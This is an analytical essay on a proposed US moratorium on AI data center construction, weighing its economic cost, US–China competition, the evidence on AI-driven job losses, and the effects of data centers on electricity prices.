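A 2025 statistic made a halt to data center construction look economically ruinous. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software was only 4 percent of US output in the first half of that year but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. But he told Fortune (2025) that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference.

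His newer estimate is much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States in late 2026 with a version that had no data center boom. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend had reached 1.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Furman assumes that 75 percent of this spending went on imports, which add nothing to American output:

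- imported: 1.3 × 0.75 ≈ 1.0 percent of GDP;
- produced at home: 1.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found the same pattern in the national accounts for 2025, with a large boost to demand but a smaller one to GDP after subtracting imports. Furman's simulation also includes the effect of rising share prices, which make households richer and more willing to spend.

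| Furman's scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Building boom alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 point |
| Building boom and stock market gains, so far | +0.6% | −0.3 point |
| Spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, by end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 point |
| Spending keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, by end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 point |

If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, according to the model. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", but warns that the estimate comes from only one model.

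A moratorium could cost the economy more than the end of a boom would, because it would also stop the building that was normal before the boom. Total investment in data centers and their equipment now runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. If the same share is imported, about $210 billion of that is American production, or 0.6 percent of GDP. The direct loss would be roughly that much if all the investment stopped, not counting the effects of any fall in share prices.

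Other construction would replace some of the lost work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that home construction fell at a 3.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 as data centers crowded it out. Furman reports that spending on commercial and industrial construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent in a year. Lower interest rates would help some of this work recover, but not soon enough for an electrician whose site has just closed.

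These figures exclude any productivity gains from AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains so far "debatable and not large", and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds small effects to date. The measurable loss from a halt is therefore modest for a country of this size. The full loss could be far larger, especially if AI proves ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, as Sanders forecasts, because a year's delay would also postpone its medicines and cheaper goods by a year. Sanders has to argue that the harms would be irreversible or arrive before these benefits.

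### Would American companies slow down or build abroad?

Warner's one-line objection about China holds only if a halt would slow American AI companies, Chinese companies would carry on, and the advantage China gained would matter.

The sponsors can hardly deny the first, since slowing AI is their aim. How much it would help China depends on the size of the American lead and on how far the halt slowed the Americans relative to the Chinese. The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Suppose the lead is L months, Chinese companies keep their present pace, and the halt cuts American progress by a fraction s. China then catches up after L ÷ s months. With a lead of six months:

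- if American progress falls by half, China draws level in 12 months;
- if it falls by a quarter, China needs 24 months.

The real s would probably start small, because researchers could keep improving their methods on existing chips, and grow as those chips aged. China might also slow down a little, since a follower learns from the leader's published methods and its models' answers. But the Federal Reserve paper found that the boom has pushed up the price of memory chips. An American halt could make them cheaper for Chinese builders, and in that limited way Warner may be literally right that China would move faster.

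American companies might not slow down much if they could build elsewhere. TBPN Digest predicted that investment would go to allies such as Canada and Australia, and compared this to factories leaving the United States in the 1990s. Sanders had cited the same factory closures to support his own case.

The prediction that companies would move abroad weakens the argument that a moratorium would help China, so opponents can't claim the full harm of both. If companies could easily move to Canada, Americans would lose the construction work, but American AI would keep most of its lead. If they could not move, the work might resume at home one day, but China would gain more in the meantime.

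### Whom the export ban would hit

On China, Ocasio-Cortez replied that the bill would also prohibit chip exports to China and other countries. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), presents the export ban as a way to "promote global AI safety coordination", because other governments would pass protections so they could buy American hardware.

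Very few countries, and probably none, would be exempt from the ban at the start. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office described the targets as countries without "equivalent safety and environmental laws", but the bill refers to all the conditions for lifting the moratorium, including shared wealth, local vetoes, union jobs and an end to subsidies. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of powerful models, but it does not require government approval of every AI product before release or share out the companies' wealth. China already requires companies to register public chatbots with a regulator, so it may be closer to the bill on product approval than Canada is. Unless the Secretary of Commerce read "comparable" very generously, the ban would initially cover Canada, Britain and Japan as well as China.

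China would lose less than American allies would, because it has less access to American chips now. The United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China again just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An ally that can buy freely today would lose all access. The ban would still put some extra pressure on China. It covers ordinary AI chips as well as advanced ones, and Chinese companies could no longer rent newly shipped American chips in third countries, because those countries could not get them either.

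The export ban is also relevant to the prediction that American companies would move abroad. The bill would forbid a company from sending servers from Texas to its own new site in Canada. But most such servers are made abroad, and Furman puts the imported share of computers at close to 90 percent. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Canada would not be exported from the United States. The bill's ban on re-exports is meant to cover such shipments, and the United States already claims legal control over some foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. It is unclear how much foreign-made hardware the bill would cover. The sponsors' summary refers to "US-origin" hardware, while the definition in the Senate text has no such limit.

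Over several years, the ban might even help Chinese chipmakers. Countries cut off from American hardware would look for another supplier, and China would be eager to sell to them once it had chips to spare. The ban's conditions are also too demanding to give the United States much leverage. Japan might well adopt safety tests to keep buying American chips, but it seems unlikely to rewrite its labor law.

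### Would China stop?

In March Sanders said that Chinese scientists shared his fears, including some fairly high up in the government. On April 29 he brought American and Chinese scientists together. The roughly 75-minute discussion, livestreamed from the Capitol, included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined online. Tsinghua's account, Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), describes the result as a joint warning.

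Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized the guest list. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Another Fox News report noted that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, and that Zeng has ties to it. These connections are a reason to treat their words with care, but they also support what Sanders had said in March, because a scientist with no connection to the government would have little chance of influencing it.

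The panel could not commit Beijing to anything, and Sanders next appealed to Presidents Trump and Xi. In May he asked them to let scientists agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior, to ensure that models are safe, and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). On September 14 he urged Trump to negotiate with Xi as Reagan had with Gorbachev over nuclear arms (Common Dreams, *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*, 2026). He also arranged a private briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties, with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026).

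Other Democrats were moving the same way. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that later that month Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails and standards for the most advanced models. Their letter also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee that received Sanders' bill. A pause that binds both countries appears to have more support in the Senate than a halt in the United States alone.

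Trump and Xi have since agreed to several measures, none of which would slow AI development in either country. At their September summit they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At Shenzhen on November 19 they agreed on "minimum guardrails", as BigGo Finance reported. Bessent said the next day that both presidents wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

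Nothing on record suggests that China would stop building because America had. The second link in the opponents' argument therefore holds against the bill as written, which would halt American construction whatever Beijing did. It is much less certain that China would refuse a mutual limit. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risked little by urging this, since the country that is behind gains whenever the one ahead slows down. Still, the American government can't credibly blame the lack of global rules on China's unwillingness while it opposes such rules itself.

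In a Senate speech on December 1, Sanders made a wider demand for laws to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, saying "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He will try again in January, when Democrats control the Senate (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He may still lack the votes, given what Fetterman and Warner said about his first attempt.

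### What a lead is worth

Even if China caught up, the opponents would still have to show that this mattered. They have a good case that it would if AI is considered as a tool. A country with better models can find weaknesses in an enemy's software sooner and plan military operations faster, and the agreement on military decisions suggests that both governments expect to use AI in war. Many Americans would also prefer that a democracy, rather than an authoritarian state, set the rules for the technology.

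Xue told Sanders' panel that the idea of a race between the United States and China is an "inaccurate narrative" and described a worldwide contest to build safe and reliable models, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). He accepted that the rivalry is real, but wanted "safe zones" where the two sides could cooperate. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't give a defense ministry any reason to want to be second.

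The better reply, which Sanders makes repeatedly, is that nobody wins by being first to build something beyond human control. Krueger told the panel that the laboratories could develop superintelligence within five years at their present pace, according to Responsible Statecraft. If its makers could not control it, a six-month lead would only determine which country made the mistake. Fetterman dismisses such talk as "AI doomsdaying". Much of the disagreement over China is therefore about whether humans can keep control of AI. People who expect AI to remain a tool want their own country to have the best one, while others see little value in protecting the lead.

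Neither side has put much emphasis on a middle position. A country that is ahead in AI can spend some months on safety without falling behind, so a lead is valuable even to someone who fears losing control of AI. A construction halt would use up that lead, and whether it improved safety would depend on what the companies and Congress did with the time.

### Evidence that would settle it

The cost of a halt is the easiest part to estimate. Furman has put his simulation online with assumptions that anyone can change, so an economist could use it before any moratorium begins to model the bill itself, with construction barred at every covered site and existing compute growing scarce.

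To judge the first step in the argument about China, Congress would need to know how much a leading model improves when its makers get no new chips. The AI companies could estimate this from their own training records, and Congress could ask for those records. It would also need a reliable count of the advanced chips that China can make or buy, because China would close the gap slowly if it were short of chips. The Commerce Department could say which countries have laws it would accept as comparable under the export ban. If none did, the ban would apply to every ally at once.

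Testing the second link requires diplomacy. Trump could offer Xi a mutual pause with inspections, as the 17 senators asked him to consider. If Xi refused, Fetterman's case would be much stronger. If Xi accepted and inspectors could verify that both countries were complying, most of the objection about China would disappear, and so would much of the need for the United States to halt alone.

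## Jobs: what the sponsors claimed and what the data show

In March, Ocasio-Cortez spoke about jobs already lost to AI, while Sanders spoke mostly about future losses. Her figure comes from a monthly count of layoffs. His claims rest on a chatbot's forecast, a study of young workers and predictions by company leaders.

### The count behind the 54,000 layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tallies the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. According to its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), employers cited AI for 54,836 of the 1,206,374 cuts they announced in 2025, or about 4.5 percent. They attributed far more to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government (293,753), and to market and economic conditions (253,206). The firm listed another 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update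 (possibly AI)". Counting all of those as AI cuts would bring the total to about 75,000.

Noor reported that Ocasio-Cortez called AI "responsible" for the layoffs. The firm, however, had called AI "responsible" for "announced layoff plans". Announced cuts may take years, happen partly through early retirement, or never happen.

The tally records only what employers say about their own decisions, so "responsible" is too strong. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, since investors like efficiency better than weak demand. Another may avoid mentioning AI so as not to alarm its staff. It is unclear which is more common.

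The count has grown quickly since she spoke. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The number is 160 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. AI's share rose even faster because total cuts fell by 41 percent, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. More than half of that decline came from government, where the DOGE cuts had ended.

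The monthly figures vary widely, with 1,265 job cuts attributed to AI in October and 20,992 in November. Consumer goods makers and insurers drove the November increase. Procter & Gamble, for example, named AI among its reasons for shrinking its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, so a single month's count can include cuts that are years away.

Even the 2026 total is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. Ocasio-Cortez cited the correct number for 2025 but was more certain about the cause than that number supports.

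### How a chatbot arrived at 97 million jobs

In his statement on Denver's halt, Sanders wrote that AI would "likely" eliminate tens of millions of jobs. Two days later he told the Senate that "a well-researched report" from his committee had found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million jobs in a decade, but he did not mention that the estimate came from ChatGPT.

The report itself is open about this. For Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), Sanders' staff used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in four steps:

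1. They took 15,638 task descriptions, covering 774 occupations, from a federal catalog of jobs. The catalog marks 11,905 of the tasks as core and the rest as supplemental.
2. They asked the model whether technology could automate each task within ten years. The choices were not at all, with a human in the loop, partially, or fully.
3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
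4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and three tasks. The model rates one core task as fully automatable and the other as not automatable, and it rates the supplemental task as partially automatable. If full automation scores 1 and partial automation 0.5 (values chosen here for illustration), then:

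- occupation score = (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.5;
- jobs lost = 100,000 × 0.5 = 50,000.

Across all occupations, the method produced an estimate of 97 million lost jobs, more than 60 percent of American employment. The estimate included the jobs of 89 percent of fast-food and counter workers, 64 percent of accountants and 47 percent of truck drivers.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that a machine able to do 40 percent of an occupation's work will eliminate 40 percent of its jobs. That is how the report reaches its figure of 1.3 million lost jobs for registered nurses. If software took over much of a nurse's paperwork, a hospital might dismiss nurses, but a short-staffed one would more likely have them see more patients. The method also ignores any new jobs that AI creates and the cost of the machines, which employers won't buy if they cost more than the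 workers they would replace.

Much of the forecast also depends on robots. The report lists the 20 occupations with the largest losses, which total about 32 million jobs. Roughly 15 million of those are in mainly physical work, such as moving freight, cleaning buildings, driving trucks and caring for people at home. A better chatbot could not do that work without a capable machine to control.

Using a language model to rate tasks can be reasonable. The Stanford study that Sanders also cited uses ratings from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, but only to sort occupations. It then counts workers from payroll records. Sanders' staff took the size of the job losses from the ratings themselves, though no model has data on the labor market of 2035.

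The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result "one potential future" in which companies push hard to replace workers. This result supports the claim that AI could replace a great many jobs, which is a good reason for Congress to prepare, but not the claim that it likely will. Nor can Congress use it to judge whether to expect ten million lost jobs or ninety million.

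### Young workers in exposed occupations

The Stanford study offers much better evidence, though for a much smaller effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzes records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. It divides occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

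The main comparison is between workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups and workers of the same age in the other three. It starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026, employment had fallen by about 11 percent among the more exposed young workers and grown by about 10 percent among the less exposed. For every 100 exposed workers at the start there were 89 at the end, when there would have been 110 if they had kept pace:

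- 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent.

Sanders told the Senate that the decline was 16 percent, which was correct for the version he cited. That version used data up to September 2025 and adjusted for changes at each firm. The authors now prefer the simpler comparison above, which shows the gap growing from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, so the Challenger count would miss most of it. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. They saw no sign of widespread job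 loss.

According to the Congressional Record, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "already making it harder for young college graduates to find decent jobs". He went further than the authors, who call their results descriptive and say that they do not show how much of the gap AI caused.

Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One of their main objections is about timing, as in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Another is about the economy. The European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-running skills mismatch, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

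*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges several limits to its finding in its summary. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks in comparisons between occupations with similar levels of education. This last result is hard to interpret, because if AI is good at exactly what people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

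They also answer their critics. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, exposed young workers had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the end of a pandemic hiring boom doesn't fully explain the later fall. AI probably explains part of it, but nobody can yet say how much.

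Studies of other groups of workers have found effects ranging from clear losses to clear gains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, summarizes several of these studies.

| Workers studied | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, to June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| Writers on one freelance platform, four months after ChatGPT | Jobs down 2%, monthly earnings down 5.2% | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
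| Freelance machine learning programmers, after ChatGPT | Demand up 24% | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Whole workforces of Denmark and the United States | No discernible effect on total employment | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, one of the Stanford authors, had found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the government's main household survey. It also cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment and total pay rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI directly replaces workers.

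These results conflict less than they seem to, because a large loss in a small group barely changes a national total. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 3 percent of all employees, a 19 percent shortfall among them would reduce total employment by about 0.6 percent (0.03 × 0.19). A national study could easily miss a change that small.

### The executives' forecasts and their deadlines

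Some of the executives' forecasts that Sanders and the bill quote have no date, while others have a deadline and a measurable result.

| Forecaster | Forecast | When made | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Farley, Ford | AI could eliminate "literally half of all white-collar jobs in the U.S." | June 2025 | About 2035 |
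| Gates, Microsoft founder | Humans "won't be needed for most things" | By October 2025 | About 2035 |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar work | February 2026 | February to August 2027 |
| Musk, xAI | "AI and robots will replace all jobs" | By February 2026 | None |

The U.S. Senate text quotes Amodei on entry-level jobs but leaves out his unemployment figure, the easiest part of his forecast to check. Unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Amodei's forecast has more than three years left, and because he said "could", even low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

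Suleyman's deadline is much closer. Shapero dates his remark to February in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, so at least ten of the 12 to 18 months have probably passed. If Suleyman meant that most white-collar workers would lose their jobs, he will almost certainly be wrong. The Stanford data show slower growth, not a collapse, in the most exposed occupations as a group, and an unemployment rate of 4 percent makes a collapse since then unlikely.

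However, he may have been talking about tasks. The bill quotes only the words "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". The preceding phrase, "most white-collar work", is the sponsors' own. In Shapero's version, he speaks of "all white-collar work".

A forecast that AI will be able to do most office tasks is much less far-fetched. The Stanford paper cites 2025 research in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. By then almost half of American workers were using AI, and total employment had hardly changed. Before a company can do without an employee, it has to reorganize its work, check the results and decide who is liable for mistakes, which all takes time.

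Companies' plans for their own staff are more modest than the forecasts for the wider workforce. The Senate HELP Committee report quotes JPMorgan Chase as expecting to cut its operations staff by about 10 percent over five years while the business grows by more than 25 percent. It also quotes Amazon as expecting AI to shrink its corporate workforce "in the next few years", without giving a number. These statements deserve more weight than Musk's because managers have to budget for them, and they suggest steady attrition more than sudden mass unemployment.

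### Was it like this with trade?

Sanders compares AI to the trade deals with Mexico and China. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, made a similar comparison at a press conference with him, recalling the "false promises of shared prosperity" that came with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), according to Shapero.

NAFTA took effect in 1994, and American factories employed more people in 1998 than in 1993. Factory employment collapsed later, falling from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in early 2010. During that decade, China joined the World Trade Organization and the United States went through two recessions. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three other economists estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The analogy is therefore much stronger for China than for Mexico.

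The experience with China supports Sanders on an important point, that a low national unemployment rate can hide local damage. The rate was below 5 percent in 2006 and 2007, while furniture and textile towns were losing the employers they depended on. A low rate today is similarly poor evidence that AI is harming nobody, and the Stanford results show this kind of local damage.

By that estimate, however, Chinese imports eliminated at most about 200,000 jobs a year, while the staff report's 97 million would be almost ten million a year, nearly 50 times as many. Trade also closed factories where people had worked for decades, whereas AI has so far mostly kept young people from being hired. A 23-year-old can change occupation more easily than a 55-year-old machinist, but may also miss the junior jobs in which people learn a profession.

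Sanders uses the comparison somewhat awkwardly, because he cites the 1990s to cast doubt on business leaders' job forecasts but asks the country to take Musk's and Gates's forecasts seriously.

His staff report cites a closer precedent from earlier automation. Economists at MIT and Boston University found that 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure over four decades came from falling relative wages among workers who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Those workers mostly kept working, but for less than they would otherwise have earned. If AI followed that pattern, a count of lost jobs would miss much of the harm.

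### Would a construction halt save jobs?

The bill would let companies keep using every existing model, and they are still learning what those models can do. If AI caused part of the 19 percent gap among young workers, the models and data centers involved already exist, and a halt would not affect them. Closing a data center construction site in Texas would give an insurer that stopped hiring junior staff in 2026 no reason to start again.

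A halt could still save some jobs by making AI more expensive. Suppose a task costs a company h dollars when a worker does it and a dollars when AI does it, and the company chooses the cheaper option. If scarce computing power multiplies the price of AI by k, the company changes its mind only when a < h < k × a. For a task that costs $10 with a worker:

- if AI costs $1, its price must rise more than tenfold to save the job;
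- if AI costs $8, a rise of 30 percent is enough, since 8 × 1.3 = $10.40.

So higher prices would mainly protect work that is only just worth automating, such as long, complicated assignments that use a lot of computing power. They would do little for someone who answers simple customer questions. Better software would also lower the price of AI during the halt, which would reduce this protection.

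The halt would protect more jobs if it also delayed stronger models. A delay would help people whose work AI cannot yet do, but only while it lasted, and its length is uncertain. It would help truck drivers less than Sanders suggests, because self-driving trucks carry their own computers and some are already on the road in Texas. Congress would have to weigh any jobs saved against the construction jobs that the halt would eliminate immediately.

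The best argument for a halt on these grounds is that it would allow time for other measures, and Sanders' staff had already proposed some in a 2025 report. Its main recommendations include a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on automation to help workers it harms, and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20 percent of their stock, but not a halt on data centers. All of these measures would also work while construction continued, and they would reach workers whose jobs are at risk from existing models.

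The staff also proposed expanding the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. The expanded law would cover smaller layoffs and require companies to report when automation is the cause. Employers could still misstate their reasons, but legally required reports would give Congress more reliable numbers than a tally of announcements. The reports would not count young people whom companies never hired, so Congress would also need to track hiring by age and occupation, as the Stanford team now does every month.

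## Electricity bills, water and climate

Ocasio-Cortez said in March that electricity bills near data centers had risen by 267 percent, from $80 to $294 a month. Such an increase would cost a household more than $2,500 extra a year. The dollar amounts look calculated rather than taken from actual bills. An increase of 267 percent multiplies a number by 3.67, and 80 × 3.67 ≈ 294, so someone probably applied the percentage from the news to an $80 bill.

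Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) reported that the percentage came from a Bloomberg review of prices at tens of thousands of places on the grid. These were wholesale prices, which utilities pay to power producers. At some places near data centers, the price in April 2025 was as much as 267 percent higher than in April 2020, according to McCullough's *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (2026), written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The starting month exaggerates the rise, because April 2020 was the first full month of pandemic lockdowns, when demand for power was low and natural gas was very cheap.

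McCullough was fact-checking a claim by Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, who wrote in June that bills near large data centers had "gone up by as much as 267%". PolitiFact rated her statement Mostly False. Warren had already used the figure in a letter to technology companies in December 2025, three months before Ocasio-Cortez spoke.

A wholesale price affects only the supply part of a bill. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, told PolitiFact that supply makes up about 30 to 50 percent of what a household pays, and the rest covers transmission, local distribution and taxes. Suppose a utility passed on the whole 267 percent to a customer with an $80 bill:

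- if supply is 30 percent of the bill ($24), that part rises to $88 and the bill to $144, an increase of 80 percent;
- if supply is 50 percent ($40), that part rises to $147 and the bill to $187, an increase of 134 percent.

Even these figures are upper limits, because a utility averages its costs over its whole territory and buys much of its power in advance, so nobody pays the price at the nearest substation. McCullough reports that the average residential price rose by 42 percent nationally over five years. The increase from March 2021 to March 2026 was 94 percent in Washington, D.C., 74 percent in Maryland and 73 percent in Maine. Maine has hardly any large data centers, so a steep rise alone doesn't show that data centers caused it.

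Ocasio-Cortez's broader complaint, that households pay some of the costs of data centers, could still be right with a much smaller number.

### How a new data center changes other people's bills

A data center can raise the wholesale price of electricity. Grid operators accept offers from power plants, cheapest first, until supply meets demand, and they pay every plant the price of the last one they needed. A large new customer may bring a more expensive plant into use, which raises the price for everyone. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, models this hour by hour across 23 regional markets. It estimates that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025, and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. Roughly half of the extra money went to plants that would have run anyway.

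Some regions also hold capacity auctions to pay power plants to be available at future times of peak demand. The organizers buy enough capacity to meet forecast demand, so a planned data center can raise bills before it is built. Bills also rise over many years to pay for new power lines and plants, as Ocasio-Cortez argued in March.

But a new customer can also make power cheaper for everyone else, because much of a utility's spending is fixed. Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year at a total cost of $1.5 billion, or $150 each. A data center then buys another million:

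- if supplying it adds $100 million, the average falls to $145 ($1.6 billion ÷ 11 million);
- if supplying it adds $250 million, the average rises to $159 ($1.75 billion ÷ 11 million).

The average falls whenever the new power costs less than the old average of $150.

Households can pay more even when the average falls, if the data center has negotiated a low rate. Suppose the data center in the cheaper case above paid only $80 million of the $100 million it cost to serve. The other customers would have to cover $1.52 billion, and their price would rise to $152. Outsiders often can't check whether a data center has such a rate. *Fact-checking Florida governor candidate James Fishback* (Putterman, 2026) quotes Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, as saying that utilities and state commissions shield data centers' rates from public review.

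### The price jump in PJM

The clearest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its capacity price for most of the region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day (one megawatt kept available for one day) between one auction and the next, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026). The higher price took effect in June 2025.

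Two analyses have estimated how much of this was due to data centers. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuses, calculated what the auction would have cost without any existing or forecast data centers. It found that data centers had added $9.3 billion, or 174 percent. The cost would therefore have been about $5.3 billion without them (9.3 ÷ 1.74), and they accounted for 64 percent of the actual total.

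*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the other analysis, by the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3). The Data Center Coalition, the trade group that opposed the bill, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication. The report attributes about half of the increase between the two auctions to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the other half to plant closures and changes in the market's rules.

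These estimates conflict less than they seem. The monitor removed every data center from its calculation, including some that had been running for years, while E3 looked only at what changed between the auctions. The causes also overlap. With supply tight, either fewer data centers or fewer plant closures might have prevented most of the jump, so how much of it is attributed to each depends on the method.

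The effect on a bill is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a home needs 3 kilowatts of capacity, a figure chosen here for illustration, and the utility passes on the full price:

- at the old price, capacity costs 0.003 × 28.92 × 365 ÷ 12 ≈ $2.60 a month;
- at the new price, it costs about $24.60 a month.

E3's share, half of the $22 increase, would be $11 a month. The monitor's share, 64 percent of the new total, would be about $16. The New York Times reported that data centers had raised a typical Ohio household's bill by at least $15 a month in the summer of 2025, or around 11 percent by Putterman's rough calculation. An increase of that size would matter to the people Ocasio-Cortez described, who skip meals to keep their power on, though it is a small fraction of $214.

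### Studies that found a small rise, or a fall

Outside PJM, the evidence is much more mixed. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Watten, Bistline and Blanford estimate that data centers lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund.

They had to deal with the possibility that data center companies choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap. A simple comparison would then make data centers look harmless. They therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences where companies build but shouldn't affect electricity prices in any other way. Theirs was the length of highway in each state under the 1947 plan for the interstate system. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers need the cables. The method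 has two steps:

1. Predict each state's data center capacity from its planned highways, after adjusting for population, economic output and household electricity sales.
2. Compare household prices with the predicted capacity instead of the actual capacity.

They report that doubling data center capacity lowers household electricity prices by 3.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. From this they conclude that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's price by about 6 percent.

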